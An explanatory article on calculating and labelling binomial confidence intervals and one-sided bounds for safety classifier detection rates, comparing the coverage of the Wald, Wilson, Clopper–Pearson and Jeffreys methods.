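# Two-sided confidence intervals for proportions, and how labelling errors mislead readers of safety benchmark results

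## What an interval for a detection rate says

A confidence interval for a proportion is a range of values for an unknown rate, calculated from a sample of successes and failures. In AI safety, the sample usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items used to measure, for example, the share of attacks that a filter catches. Suppose safety classifier A, a program that flags harmful prompts sent to an AI model, detects 95 of 100 harmful prompts in a test. A buyer or regulator wants to know how often A will catch harmful prompts that were not in the test, and 95% is only an estimate of that rate.

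Many published results give an estimate but not its uncertainty. Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that most question-and-answer tests of language models still lacked error bars. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched a psychology database for articles that used language models and reported performance figures, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. That search was informal and covered psychology, so it is weak evidence about safety research.

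### The rate and its denominator

The detection rate is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier flags. Machine-learning papers often call it recall or the true positive rate. Its denominator includes only harmful items, so A's observed detection rate is 95/100. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate, here 5/100.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. A's test contained no harmless items, so readers can't infer from its score of 95 how many innocent users A would block. A program that flagged every prompt would score 100 of 100 on the same test.

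Denominators are easy to get wrong when harmful and harmless items are in the same file. In Anglin's worked example, human readers marked 300 of 2,000 texts as containing the target content. The model found 264 of those 300, so its detection rate is 88%, with a sample size of 300. The other 1,700 texts help estimate the false positive rate but don't make the detection rate more precise.

### The binomial model

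Getting from 95 of 100 to a statement about unseen prompts takes a model of how test scores vary, and the usual choice is the binomial. It treats the test as n trials, each of which ends in a detection with probability p. The chance of exactly k detections is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. Here p is the true detection rate, which nobody observes, and k/n is the estimate of it. The model is much older than AI testing. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, a technical note from the US standards institute NIST, applies it to instruments that must detect radioactive sources, and statistically a prompt filter poses the same problem.

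We can use the formula to calculate how much luck affects a score on 100 prompts. If A's true rate is 95%, about 97% of such tests will produce a score from 91 to 99. If its true rate is 90%, it will still score 95 or better in about 6% of tests, but at 85% it will do so in only about 0.2%. So a score of 95 is fairly compatible with a true rate of 90% but very hard to reconcile with 85%. A confidence interval uses this kind of reasoning to give a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the score.

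The model rests on three assumptions.

1. The number of trials is fixed in advance. A tester who keeps adding prompts until the score looks good has broken this one.
2. Every trial has the same probability of detection.
3. The trials are independent, meaning that a miss on one prompt does not make a miss on another more or less likely. Twenty rewordings of one attack are not twenty independent trials, and a later section deals with what happens then.

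The second assumption holds if the testers draw each prompt at random from one large pool, even though some harmful prompts are blatant and others are well disguised. Every draw then has the same chance of producing a detection, which is the average over the pool. If the testers instead fix a quota of easy and hard prompts, the binomial model slightly overstates how much the score varies. With 50 prompts that A catches 99% of the time and 50 that it catches 91% of the time, the standard deviation of the score is 2.14 detections, against 2.18 under the model. This error is harmless and on the cautious side, since it makes the interval slightly too wide.

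Many classifiers are deterministic. If A is one of them, it will detect the same 95 of the 100 prompts every time, so rerunning it introduces no chance. Miller locates the chance in the selection of prompts, treating the test questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. The true rate is A's rate over that population, and the measured rate depends on which 100 prompts were drawn. (If the system's answers to the same prompt vary, that adds a second source of chance.) This is an idealisation, since benchmark authors mostly write or collect their prompts and seldom sample them from a larger set. It also means that "unseen prompts" can only be prompts of the same kind as those in the test, so no interval calculated from the old prompts allows for a new trick that attackers find next month.

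### Standard error, level and coverage

The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the observed rate over repeated samples. Under the binomial model, the true standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, the analyst substitutes the observed rate. For A this gives √(0.95 × 0.05/100) = 0.0218, or about 2.2 percentage points. Four times as many prompts would only halve the standard error, to 1.1 points. Using too large a denominator understates the standard error. In Anglin's example, it is 1.9 points with the correct 300 texts, but an analyst who used all 2,000 would report 0.7.

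When n is large and p is not too close to 0 or 1, the observed rate is roughly normally distributed around the true rate. It falls within one standard error of the true rate in about 68% of samples, and within 1.96 standard errors in about 95%. An error bar of plus or minus one standard error is therefore roughly a 68% interval, though readers may assume otherwise.

The nominal level is the stated confidence level, usually 95%. Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals actually contain the true rate. Anglin measures coverage by fixing a true rate, say 80%, drawing many random samples of the same size, calculating an interval from each, and counting the share of intervals that contain 80%. Simulation is unnecessary for a single proportion. A test of 100 prompts has only 101 possible scores, so one can calculate the interval for each score and add up the binomial probabilities of the scores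 whose intervals contain the true rate.

A procedure's actual coverage can differ from its nominal level, which is the coverage it is designed to have. For some common procedures, the difference is large when samples are small or rates are close to 100%, as detection rates for safety classifiers tend to be. The next section gives the formulas and their actual coverage.

### Two ends or one

A 95% confidence interval misses the true rate in 5% of repeated samples. The true rate may be below the lower limit, which means the test overestimated the classifier's detection rate, or above the upper limit, which means the test underestimated it. An equal-tailed two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for each kind of error. A one-sided 95% bound has only one limit, so it allows the whole 5% at that end. For example, a one-sided lower bound of 90% means the true rate is claimed to be at least 90%, with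 no claim about how high it might be.

The familiar multipliers follow from this split. On a normal curve, 2.5% of the area lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, and 5% lies more than 1.645 above it. The curve is symmetric, so the same distances hold below. A two-sided 95% interval therefore uses 1.96 and a one-sided 95% bound uses 1.645. For A, 1.96 standard errors come to 4.3 points and 1.645 standard errors to 3.6 points. (These figures only illustrate the multipliers, because at 95 of 100 the normal curve is already a rough guide.)

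The choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval depends on the decision. An operator who will deploy A only if it catches at least 90% of attacks needs only a one-sided lower bound. Someone who wants to know how well A performs needs both ends of a two-sided interval. Both can correctly be labelled "95%", but the one-sided lower bound is closer to the observed rate than the lower end of the two-sided interval. A reader who mistakes the one-sided bound for that lower end will think the test was more precise than it was.

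### What the 95% refers to

A's score and the customary confidence level are both 95% by coincidence. A classifier that detected 60 of 100 prompts would also get a 95% interval.

Suppose the two-sided 95% interval for A runs from 89% to 98%. A's true rate is a fixed number that is either inside that range or outside it. The 95% describes the procedure. If an analyst applied it to many tests that satisfied its assumptions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that A's true rate lies between 89% and 98%. If five earlier tests of A on similar prompts had each found a rate near 80%, the new interval would be the same, because its calculation uses only the new data, but anyone who knew about the earlier tests would think it less than 95% likely to contain A's true rate.

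Under the normal approximation, a repeat test of the same size scores inside the first test's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the repeat score has sampling error of its own and the first interval may not be centred on the true rate. Scientifically Sound's *Common misinterpretations of statistical tests* (2016) lists as a misreading the belief that 95% of estimates from later studies will fall inside the present interval. So if A is tested again on 100 fresh prompts and scores outside the printed range, that alone is no sign that A has changed.

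The correct reading of a confidence interval is awkward, perhaps unavoidably. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misreadings of these concepts, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write that no interpretation of them is at once "simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof".

A 95% Bayesian credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Lu explains that this probability comes from combining the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test. It can differ from the share of such intervals that would contain the true rate in repeated samples.

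### A second classifier, and a complete label

Classifier B takes the same test, on the same 100 harmful prompts, and detects 88. Its observed miss rate is 12%, and its standard error is 3.2 points, larger than A's because p(1 − p) grows as the rate moves towards 50%. A classifier with a true detection rate of 92% would score 95 or better in about 18% of tests and 88 or worse in about 10%, so neither score on its own would be much of a surprise from such a classifier. For judging whether A is really better than B, it also matters which prompts each one missed, and the two totals don't show this. B's 12 misses may include all 5 of A's, or the two classifiers may have no misses in common.

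To make sense of an interval for either classifier, a reader needs five items:

- the count of detections
- the number of trials, which must be the denominator of the rate in question
- the method of calculation
- the nominal level
- whether the result is a two-sided interval or a one-sided bound

The first two matter most, because a reader can calculate everything else from them. A rate of 95% reported alone could mean 19 of 20, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, or 950 of 1,000, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Miller recommends printing the number of questions next to every score for much the same reason.

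An interval's label should name the method used, because the same words can refer to different calculations. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a study of how language models' accuracy falls as tasks get harder, marks "95% confidence intervals" on its graphs. It calculates them from a flat prior over all possible accuracies, so they are Bayesian intervals, although "confidence interval" is a non-Bayesian term. The paper describes this procedure, so a careful reader can work out what the intervals are, but the label alone would mislead. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist that also calls for the method and its assumptions. The checklist permits error bars of one standard error, provided the paper labels them that way.

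*CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic reasoning puzzles, labels its interval almost exactly as a paper should. Its appendix defines k correct answers out of n trials, names the Wilson method, and states the level, 90%, and the multiplier, 1.645. Its one error is to call this multiplier the 90% quantile of the normal curve. It is the 95% quantile, with 5% of the curve above it, so using it on both sides leaves 90% in the middle. Because the multiplier is printed, a reader can still confirm that the interval is a two-sided 90% one.

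For classifier A, a complete label takes one line: 95 of 100 harmful prompts detected; two-sided 95% Wilson interval, 88.8% to 97.8%.

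## How the standard intervals are calculated and how often they cover the true rate

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) counts more than 55 ways to turn a score such as 95 of 100 into an interval. The four that matter most for reading benchmark results are the Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals. Each of the first three contains every possible true rate under which a test would not find the observed score surprising, and they differ only in the test used. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, but its limits are close to those of the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

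In the formulas below, k is the number of detections, n is the number of harmful prompts, and p̂ = k/n is the observed rate. The multiplier z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. For classifier A, k = 95 and n = 100.

### The Wald interval

The Wald test counts how many standard errors separate the observed rate from a candidate rate p, and it estimates the standard error from the data:

(p̂ − p) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

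A candidate survives if the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Since p appears only in the numerator, the surviving candidates are easy to find:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With A's standard error of 0.0218, the Wald interval runs from 90.7% to 99.3%. Most introductory textbooks teach this interval. Papers on AI evaluation often call it the central limit theorem interval, after the theorem that the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed.

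### The Wilson interval

The Wald test is slightly inconsistent. To judge whether A's true rate could be 85%, one should ask how much scores would vary if it were 85%, and the binomial model answers that directly. In 1927 Edwin B. Wilson proposed an interval that does this. Its test, which statisticians now call the score test, uses the standard error that the candidate rate implies:

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

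Now p appears in the denominator too. Squaring the expression and setting it equal to z² gives a quadratic equation for the two limits:

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² = 0

Its solutions are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For A, z²/n is 0.0384 and the equation becomes 1.0384p² − 1.9384p + 0.9025 = 0. The interval is centred on 93.3% with a half-width of 4.5 points, so it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%.

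We can check these limits against the test. If the true rate were 88.8%, the standard error would be 3.15 points, and A's observed rate of 95% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 97.8%, the standard error would be 1.45 points, and 95% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. Because the standard error is larger at the lower limit, the interval extends 6.2 points below the observed rate but only 2.8 points above it.

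The centre is lower than 95% because the formula pulls it towards 50%, by the same amount as adding z²/2 (about 1.92) detections and the same number of misses to the data. With 1,000 prompts the pull would be tiny. Classifier B detected 88 of the 100 prompts, so its Wilson interval is 80.2% to 93.0%.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's interval of 1934 uses binomial probabilities with no normal curve. Let X be the number of detections in n trials. The lower limit L and the upper limit U solve

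P(X ≥ k, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

P(X ≤ k, if the true rate is U) = 0.025

The lower limit of A's Clopper–Pearson interval is 88.7%, because a classifier with that true rate scores 95 or better in 2.5% of tests. The upper limit is 98.4%, because a classifier with that true rate scores 95 or worse in 2.5% of tests.

Software calculates the limits from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. L is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), here Beta(95, 6), and U is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), here Beta(96, 5). Many textbooks call this the "exact" interval because it uses exact binomial probabilities, but its coverage isn't exactly 95%.

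### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys method starts with a prior distribution for the true rate, Beta(1/2, 1/2). Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the data. For A the product is proportional to

p^95 × (1 − p)^5 × p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2) = p^94.5 × (1 − p)^4.5

which is the shape of a Beta(95.5, 5.5) distribution. In general the result is Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), as if the analyst had seen half a detection and half a miss before the test. The interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, here from 89.4% to 98.1%.

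*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a different prior, the flat Beta(1, 1), which gives every true rate the same weight before any data are seen. For A, this prior produces an interval of 88.8% to 97.8%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

### Two variants, and the results side by side

The Agresti–Coull interval has the same simple form as the Wald interval but the same centre as the Wilson interval. At the 95% level, it can be calculated approximately by adding two detections and two misses, then applying the Wald formula. For A, this gives 97 detections out of 104 and an interval of 88.5% to 98.1%. The Agresti–Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval.

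The mid-P interval differs from Clopper–Pearson only in counting half the probability of the observed score when adding up each tail. For A, the interval is 89.3% to 98.1%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Jeffreys limits closely approximate the mid-P limits, so someone who rejects Bayesian priors still has a reason to use Jeffreys.

| Method | 95% interval for 95 of 100 | Width in points |
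|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.7% to 99.3% | 8.5 |
| Wilson | 88.8% to 97.8% | 9.0 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.7% to 98.4% | 9.6 |
| Jeffreys | 89.4% to 98.1% | 8.7 |
| Agresti–Coull | 88.5% to 98.1% | 9.6 |
| Mid-P | 89.3% to 98.1% | 8.9 |

An operator who required the lower end of the two-sided interval to be above 90% would accept A under the Wald method but reject it under every other method in the table.

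### Why Wald fails near 0% and 100%

The most obvious failures of the Wald interval are impossible limits and zero width. If a classifier detects 97, 98 or 99 of 100 prompts, the upper limit is above 100%. If it detects all 100, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. (A later section covers perfect scores.) Both failures occur in practice. Hofer and Held recalculated a study of COVID-19 self-tests in which 246 of 248 uninfected people tested negative, and the Wald interval ran from 98.1% to 100.3%. Bowyer and colleagues found both failures on a 20-question benchmark of how well language models use software tools.

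Cutting off the interval at 100% removes the impossible values but doesn't fix the underlying problem. The Wald method uses the observed score both as the centre of the interval and to estimate the standard error, so a score that is high by chance distorts both. Suppose A's true rate is 95% and it scores 98. The centre is 3 points too high, and the estimated standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.4. The interval therefore starts at 95.3%, just above the true rate. The probability of scoring 98 or better is 11.8%, so misses of this kind alone are more than twice as frequent as the 5% that a 95% interval should allow in total.

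The table gives the exact coverage of nominal 95% intervals, summed over the possible scores, for tests of 100 prompts at four true rates.

| True detection rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| 98% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

When the true rate is 99%, Wald intervals from 100-item tests miss it more than a third of the time. Nearly all of these misses come from perfect scores, which have a probability of 36.6% and always produce a zero-width interval. The Wald interval becomes less reliable as the classifier improves, so it is poorly suited to reporting results for good safety classifiers.

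Textbooks usually warn that the Wald interval performs poorly here. Brown and colleagues collected these warnings from 11 popular textbooks. A common one allows the interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. A classifier with a true rate of 95% just meets that rule on 100 prompts, but the interval's coverage in that case is 87.7%, as the table shows. Brown and colleagues prove that however large n becomes, some rates satisfy the rule and still have coverage of about 87.5% or lower. Raising the minimum from 5 to 10 increases that figure only to 92.6%.

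The main problem with Wald intervals is where they are centred, rather than their length. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval at any sample size when the observed rate is between 15% and 85%. Near 100%, the distribution of scores has a long tail towards lower scores, so an interval that extends equally far on both sides of the observed rate fits it badly.

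### Why coverage oscillates

Coverage in the table also rises and falls for the other methods. For Jeffreys, it goes from 95.6% to 93.5% and then to 98.5% as the true rate rises from 90% to 98%. This happens because scores count whole prompts, so there are only 101 possible scores and 101 possible intervals. Coverage is the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain the true rate. A slight change in the true rate changes each score's probability slightly, but when the true rate crosses the end of an interval, that score's entire probability is added to or removed from the total.

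A's Wilson interval is an example. Its upper limit is 97.846%, so the interval for a score of 95 includes a true rate of 97.84% but not one of 97.85%. Coverage drops from 97.8% to 93.5% between those two rates, even though the difference in a classifier's performance is too small to matter.

The jumps are larger for the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues calculate that with 100 trials, the nominal 95% interval has coverage of 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. All the methods here treat successes and failures alike, so the same figures apply to detection rates of 89.4% and 89.3%.

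Coverage can also change abruptly with the size of the test. In another of their examples, the true rate is 0.5%, such as the miss rate of a classifier that detects 99.5% of attacks. Wald coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 prompts, then falls to 79.2% at 592. With one miss in 591 prompts, the interval just reaches the true rate, but with one miss in 592 it falls just short. About 15% of tests of that size have exactly one miss, which accounts for the drop. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 prompts, then falls to 85.2% at 954. Adding a single prompt to a benchmark could therefore make the interval much less reliable without the developer noticing.

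Coverage oscillates noticeably unless the interval's limits depend partly on an additional random draw, and nobody wants a published result that depends on one. Brown and colleagues call combinations of true rate and sample size "lucky" or "unlucky", but nobody can tell which kind a given test has, because the true rate is unknown. A method therefore has to be judged by how it performs across many possible true rates.

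### Why the "exact" interval covers too often

Clopper–Pearson allows at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side. Scores are whole numbers, so their probabilities rarely add up to exactly 2.5%, and the actual error is usually smaller. Suppose again that the true rate is 95%. A score of 100 has a probability of 0.6%, and its interval excludes the true rate. The interval for 99 must include it, because scores of 99 and 100 have a combined probability of 3.7%. At the low end, scores of 90 or less have a probability of 2.8%, which is also over the limit, so only the intervals for scores of 89 or less exclude the true rate. Those scores have a probability of 1.1%. The total error is 1.7%, and coverage is 98.3%.

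The method always rounds toward higher coverage, so it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. The excess over 95% shrinks as n grows, because each possible score becomes less probable. The mid-P interval removes most of this excess by counting only half the probability of the borderline score, but it no longer guarantees 95% coverage.

### Average coverage in calculations and simulations

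Agresti and Coull summarised each method by averaging its exact coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1, weighting every rate equally. Their results for nominal 95% intervals were as follows.

| Number of trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Mid-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
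| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 95.3% |

Average coverage can hide large errors that cancel out. The root mean square distance from 95% avoids this, and at 100 trials it was 0.8 percentage points for Wilson, 1.7 for Clopper–Pearson and 9.4 for Wald. Wilson's coverage was between 93% and 97% for 96.8% of the possible true rates, compared with 83.0% for Clopper–Pearson. Some textbooks suggest replacing 1.96 in the Wald interval with the slightly larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, but this raised its average coverage only to 92.6%.

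Equal weight on all true rates isn't ideal for safety work, where most rates of interest are above 90%. Agresti and Coull also tried a weighting centred on a rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and report similar results. By symmetry, these results also apply to a weighting centred on a detection rate of 90%.

Wilson's coverage is low for some true rates close to 100%. With 100 trials, the upper Wilson limit for a score of 99 is 99.82%. If the true rate is higher than that, only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, so coverage equals the probability of a perfect score, which is 83.8% just above the limit. A larger test moves this dip closer to 100% but doesn't make it shallower. The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip, to about 88% at a true rate just below 97.5% with 100 trials. Brown and colleagues remove the Jeffreys dip by using the Clopper–Pearson limit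 when the score is perfect. These regions are narrow, but an excellent classifier's true rate may well be in one of them.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated language-model evaluations with independent questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this experiment five times. At 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals, which are based on the central limit theorem, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated for a nearly identical set-up. The Wald intervals were also wider than they needed to be for the coverage they achieved. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior did well at all four sizes.

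The Bayesian intervals' good coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the true rates were drawn from the same flat prior that the intervals assume, which guarantees exactly nominal coverage on average. The Wilson interval had no such advantage. The shortfall at 92.5% is fairly mild because that average includes easy cases in the middle of the range. For a classifier whose true rate is 99%, coverage is 63.3%.

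Bowyer and colleagues also tried the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. Its coverage also fell well short of the nominal level. If every observed result is a detection, every result in the new samples is too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

The newest comparison is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. For pass-or-fail data, Arawjo simulated 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for the single-rate intervals. He then tested the intervals on real model outputs by drawing small random subsets from large benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the truth and checking how often the intervals contained it. The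 real data came from 15 model-benchmark pairings in one public collection, including the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, and from his own runs of six models on nine benchmarks.

For a single pass rate measured on 15 to 100 items, evalstats now uses the Wilson interval by default. Arawjo chose the defaults based on coverage, width and worst-case coverage together, and he strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The real data make the comparison more convincing than simulation alone would. However, random subsets are closer to independent draws than most hand-written safety tests, so his study provides little evidence about sets of closely related prompts.

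Coverage alone isn't enough to choose the best method, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true rate. Hofer and Held combine coverage and width in one penalty, the interval score, where lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus, if the interval misses the true rate, 40 times the distance between the true rate and the nearer limit. If A's true rate were 88%, its Wilson interval would miss by 0.8 points and score about 42, while its Wald interval would miss by 2.7 points and score about 118.

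Hofer and Held compared 11 intervals for tests of 10 to 100 trials. With equal weight on all true rates, the flat-prior Bayesian interval and Wilson did best. With extra weight on rates near 0 and 1, Jeffreys ranked first for 10 trials and Wilson fourth. Wald was last under both weightings. Hofer and Held point out that each Bayesian winner's prior matched the weighting, so the first places partly reflect the choice of weights. They regard extreme rates as especially important for the accuracy of diagnostic tests, and the same holds for classifiers that should catch nearly every attack.

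### Guaranteed minimum or right on average

Everyone in this debate rejects the Wald interval, but they disagree about what "95%" should mean. The strict definition requires coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is, and only Clopper–Pearson, of the four main methods, achieves that. The looser definition requires only that coverage be close to 95% for most true rates, so it can be sometimes above and sometimes below.

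Agresti and Coull defend the looser reading. They argue that most people who use intervals think of the confidence level as average performance over many problems, and would rather have a narrower interval that usually covers the true rate about 95% of the time than a wider one that covers it 98% or 99% of the time. Other statisticians disagreed in comments printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected that the paper treats too much coverage as just as bad as too little, when they would prefer too much. They also noted that the Jeffreys interval tends to cover too little for true rates between 80% and 95%, which is where many safety classifiers are.

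Brown and colleagues replied that nearly all statistical models are approximations, so a 95% label can rarely mean more than "close to 95%". They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes accurate enough for a real guarantee, but thought that guaranteeing coverage made the intervals too wide. Corcoran and Mehta had proposed two intervals that guarantee 95% coverage and are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. One of them, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, was already available in commercial software. Brown and colleagues took the comparison to show that even these could be 8% to 10% longer on average than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. Corcoran and Mehta called the same differences mostly negligible.

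Further calculation won't settle this, because the right answer depends on what the interval is for.

Certification is the strongest case for Clopper–Pearson. A regulator who certifies A is dealing with one classifier that has one true rate, and it is little comfort that the method would have done well on average over other rates. The developer may also have chosen the size of the test, and could pick a size at which a looser method happens to fall short near the pass mark. A guaranteed minimum closes that loophole, provided that the binomial assumptions hold. (Related prompts can break them, as a later section explains.)

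For A, the coverage guarantee adds little width. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 7% wider than Wilson and 11% wider than Jeffreys, and it would need roughly 14% more prompts to match Wilson's width. Nearly all the extra width over Wilson is at the upper end, which matters less to a certifier. The lower limits are 88.7% for Clopper–Pearson and 88.8% for Wilson. Many certification decisions need only a one-sided lower bound, which the next section covers.

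For routine reporting, Wilson or Jeffreys is the better choice. Benchmark prompts are seldom a true random sample, so a strict coverage guarantee would rarely hold in practice and does not justify a wider interval. Analysts can calculate Wilson with a pocket calculator or SciPy, a standard Python library. Jeffreys needs software or an approximation, but its coverage is better at a true rate of 99%, as long as the analyst uses the Clopper–Pearson limit for perfect scores.

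Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger tests they recommend Agresti–Coull, because it is simpler and performs about as well at that size. This advice suits mid-range rates better than high detection rates. For A, the Agresti–Coull interval is as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval but lacks its coverage guarantee.

The choice of interval matters less as benchmarks grow. For a classifier that detects 950 of 1,000 prompts, the Wilson interval is 93.5% to 96.2% and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 93.5% to 96.3%.

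## Two-sided intervals and one-sided bounds

Classifier A detected 95 of 100 harmful prompts. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a two-sided 95% interval that starts at 88.7% and a one-sided 95% lower bound of 89.8%. If a contract requires a detection rate of "at least 89%, with 95% confidence", the classifier fails under the two-sided interval but passes under the one-sided bound. Both calculations are correct, and the contract's wording doesn't specify which one to use.

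### Converting between the two

An equal-tailed interval divides its permitted error evenly between its two ends, which gives two conversion rules:

- Each end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound.
- A one-sided 95% lower bound and a one-sided 95% upper bound together make a two-sided 90% interval.

The second rule follows from adding the two bounds' error rates. The lower bound fails when it lands above the true rate, and the upper bound fails when it lands below. They can't both fail in the same test, because the lower bound is always below the upper one, so the two 5% error rates add up to 10%. That leaves 90% confidence for the two-sided interval.

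In general, each end of a two-sided interval with level C is a one-sided bound with level (1 + C)/2. Two one-sided bounds with level L make an interval with level 2L − 1.

| Two-sided level | One-sided level of each end | Normal multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 1.282 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.645 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 1.960 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 2.576 |

Lu gives the same rule for radiation detectors. For A, the two one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bounds, 89.8% and 98.0%, are the ends of the two-sided 90% interval. The two-sided 95% interval is wider at both ends, from 88.7% to 98.4%.

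Under the normal approximation, a two-sided 95% interval needs (1.96/1.645)², or about 1.42, times as many prompts to put its lower end as close to the observed rate as a one-sided 95% bound. A reader who mistakes A's 89.8% for the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval treats the result as if the developer had run about 42 more prompts than it did.

For most methods, changing the confidence level means recalculating the limits from the counts. Only the Wald interval lets a reader rescale each limit's distance from the observed rate instead. The next table gives A's lower limit in both versions.

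| Method | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Mid-P | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Jeffreys | 89.4% | 90.4% |

If the contract required 90% instead of 89%, the choice of method would matter too, because among the one-sided bounds, A would fail only with Clopper–Pearson. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 90% scores 95 or better in 5.8% of tests, slightly more than the 5% that a one-sided 95% bound permits. Of these methods, only Clopper–Pearson strictly enforces that limit.

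### How the errors divide between the two ends

The conversion rules apply to nominal levels. Depending on the method, the true proportion may fall beyond a given end of a 95% interval more or less than 2.5% of the time. Ordinary coverage figures add the two tail errors together, so they don't show the error rate at each end.

The table below splits the misses by direction for tests of 100 prompts. In each cell, the first figure is how often the whole two-sided 95% interval lies above the true detection rate, making the classifier look better than it is. The second is how often the whole interval lies below the true rate. Ideally, both would be 2.5%.

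| True detection rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.8% / 1.0% | 2.4% / 4.0% | 2.4% / 2.1% | 2.4% / 2.1% |
| 95% | 11.8% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 2.8% | 0.6% / 1.1% | 3.7% / 2.8% |
| 98% | 13.3% / 0.1% | 0% / 5.1% | 0% / 1.5% | 0% / 1.5% |
| 99% | 36.6% / 0.1% | 0% / 7.9% | 0% / 1.8% | 0% / 1.8% |

When the Wald interval misses the classifier's true performance, it is nearly always too high. A buyer relies mostly on the lower end, so the interval is worse for safety work than its coverage suggests.

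The Wilson interval errs in the other direction. At a true rate of 98%, its coverage is 94.9%, close to the nominal 95%, but it misses only when its upper limit is below the true rate. Using the lower limit to certify a good classifier is therefore safer than the nominal level implies, while anyone who uses the upper limit to argue that the classifier can't be as good as its developer claims will be wrong twice as often as that level implies.

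The imbalance can be much larger in small tests. With 20 prompts and one miss, the Wilson interval for the miss rate starts at 0.888%. If the true miss rate is just under that, any test with at least one miss gives an interval wholly above the true rate. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99112^20, or 16.3%, compared with the nominal 2.5%. An ordinary coverage check would detect this problem, because total coverage is only 83.7%. It would not detect the imbalance at a true miss rate of 4.2%, where coverage is 95.0% but the whole 5.0% error comes from intervals that lie above the true rate.

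Wilson's one-sided upper limits cover the true rate a little too often when it is low and too rarely when it is high, and the lower limits do the reverse. In *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) explain that these errors are easy to overlook because they partly cancel in graphs of two-sided coverage, the kind researchers usually draw.

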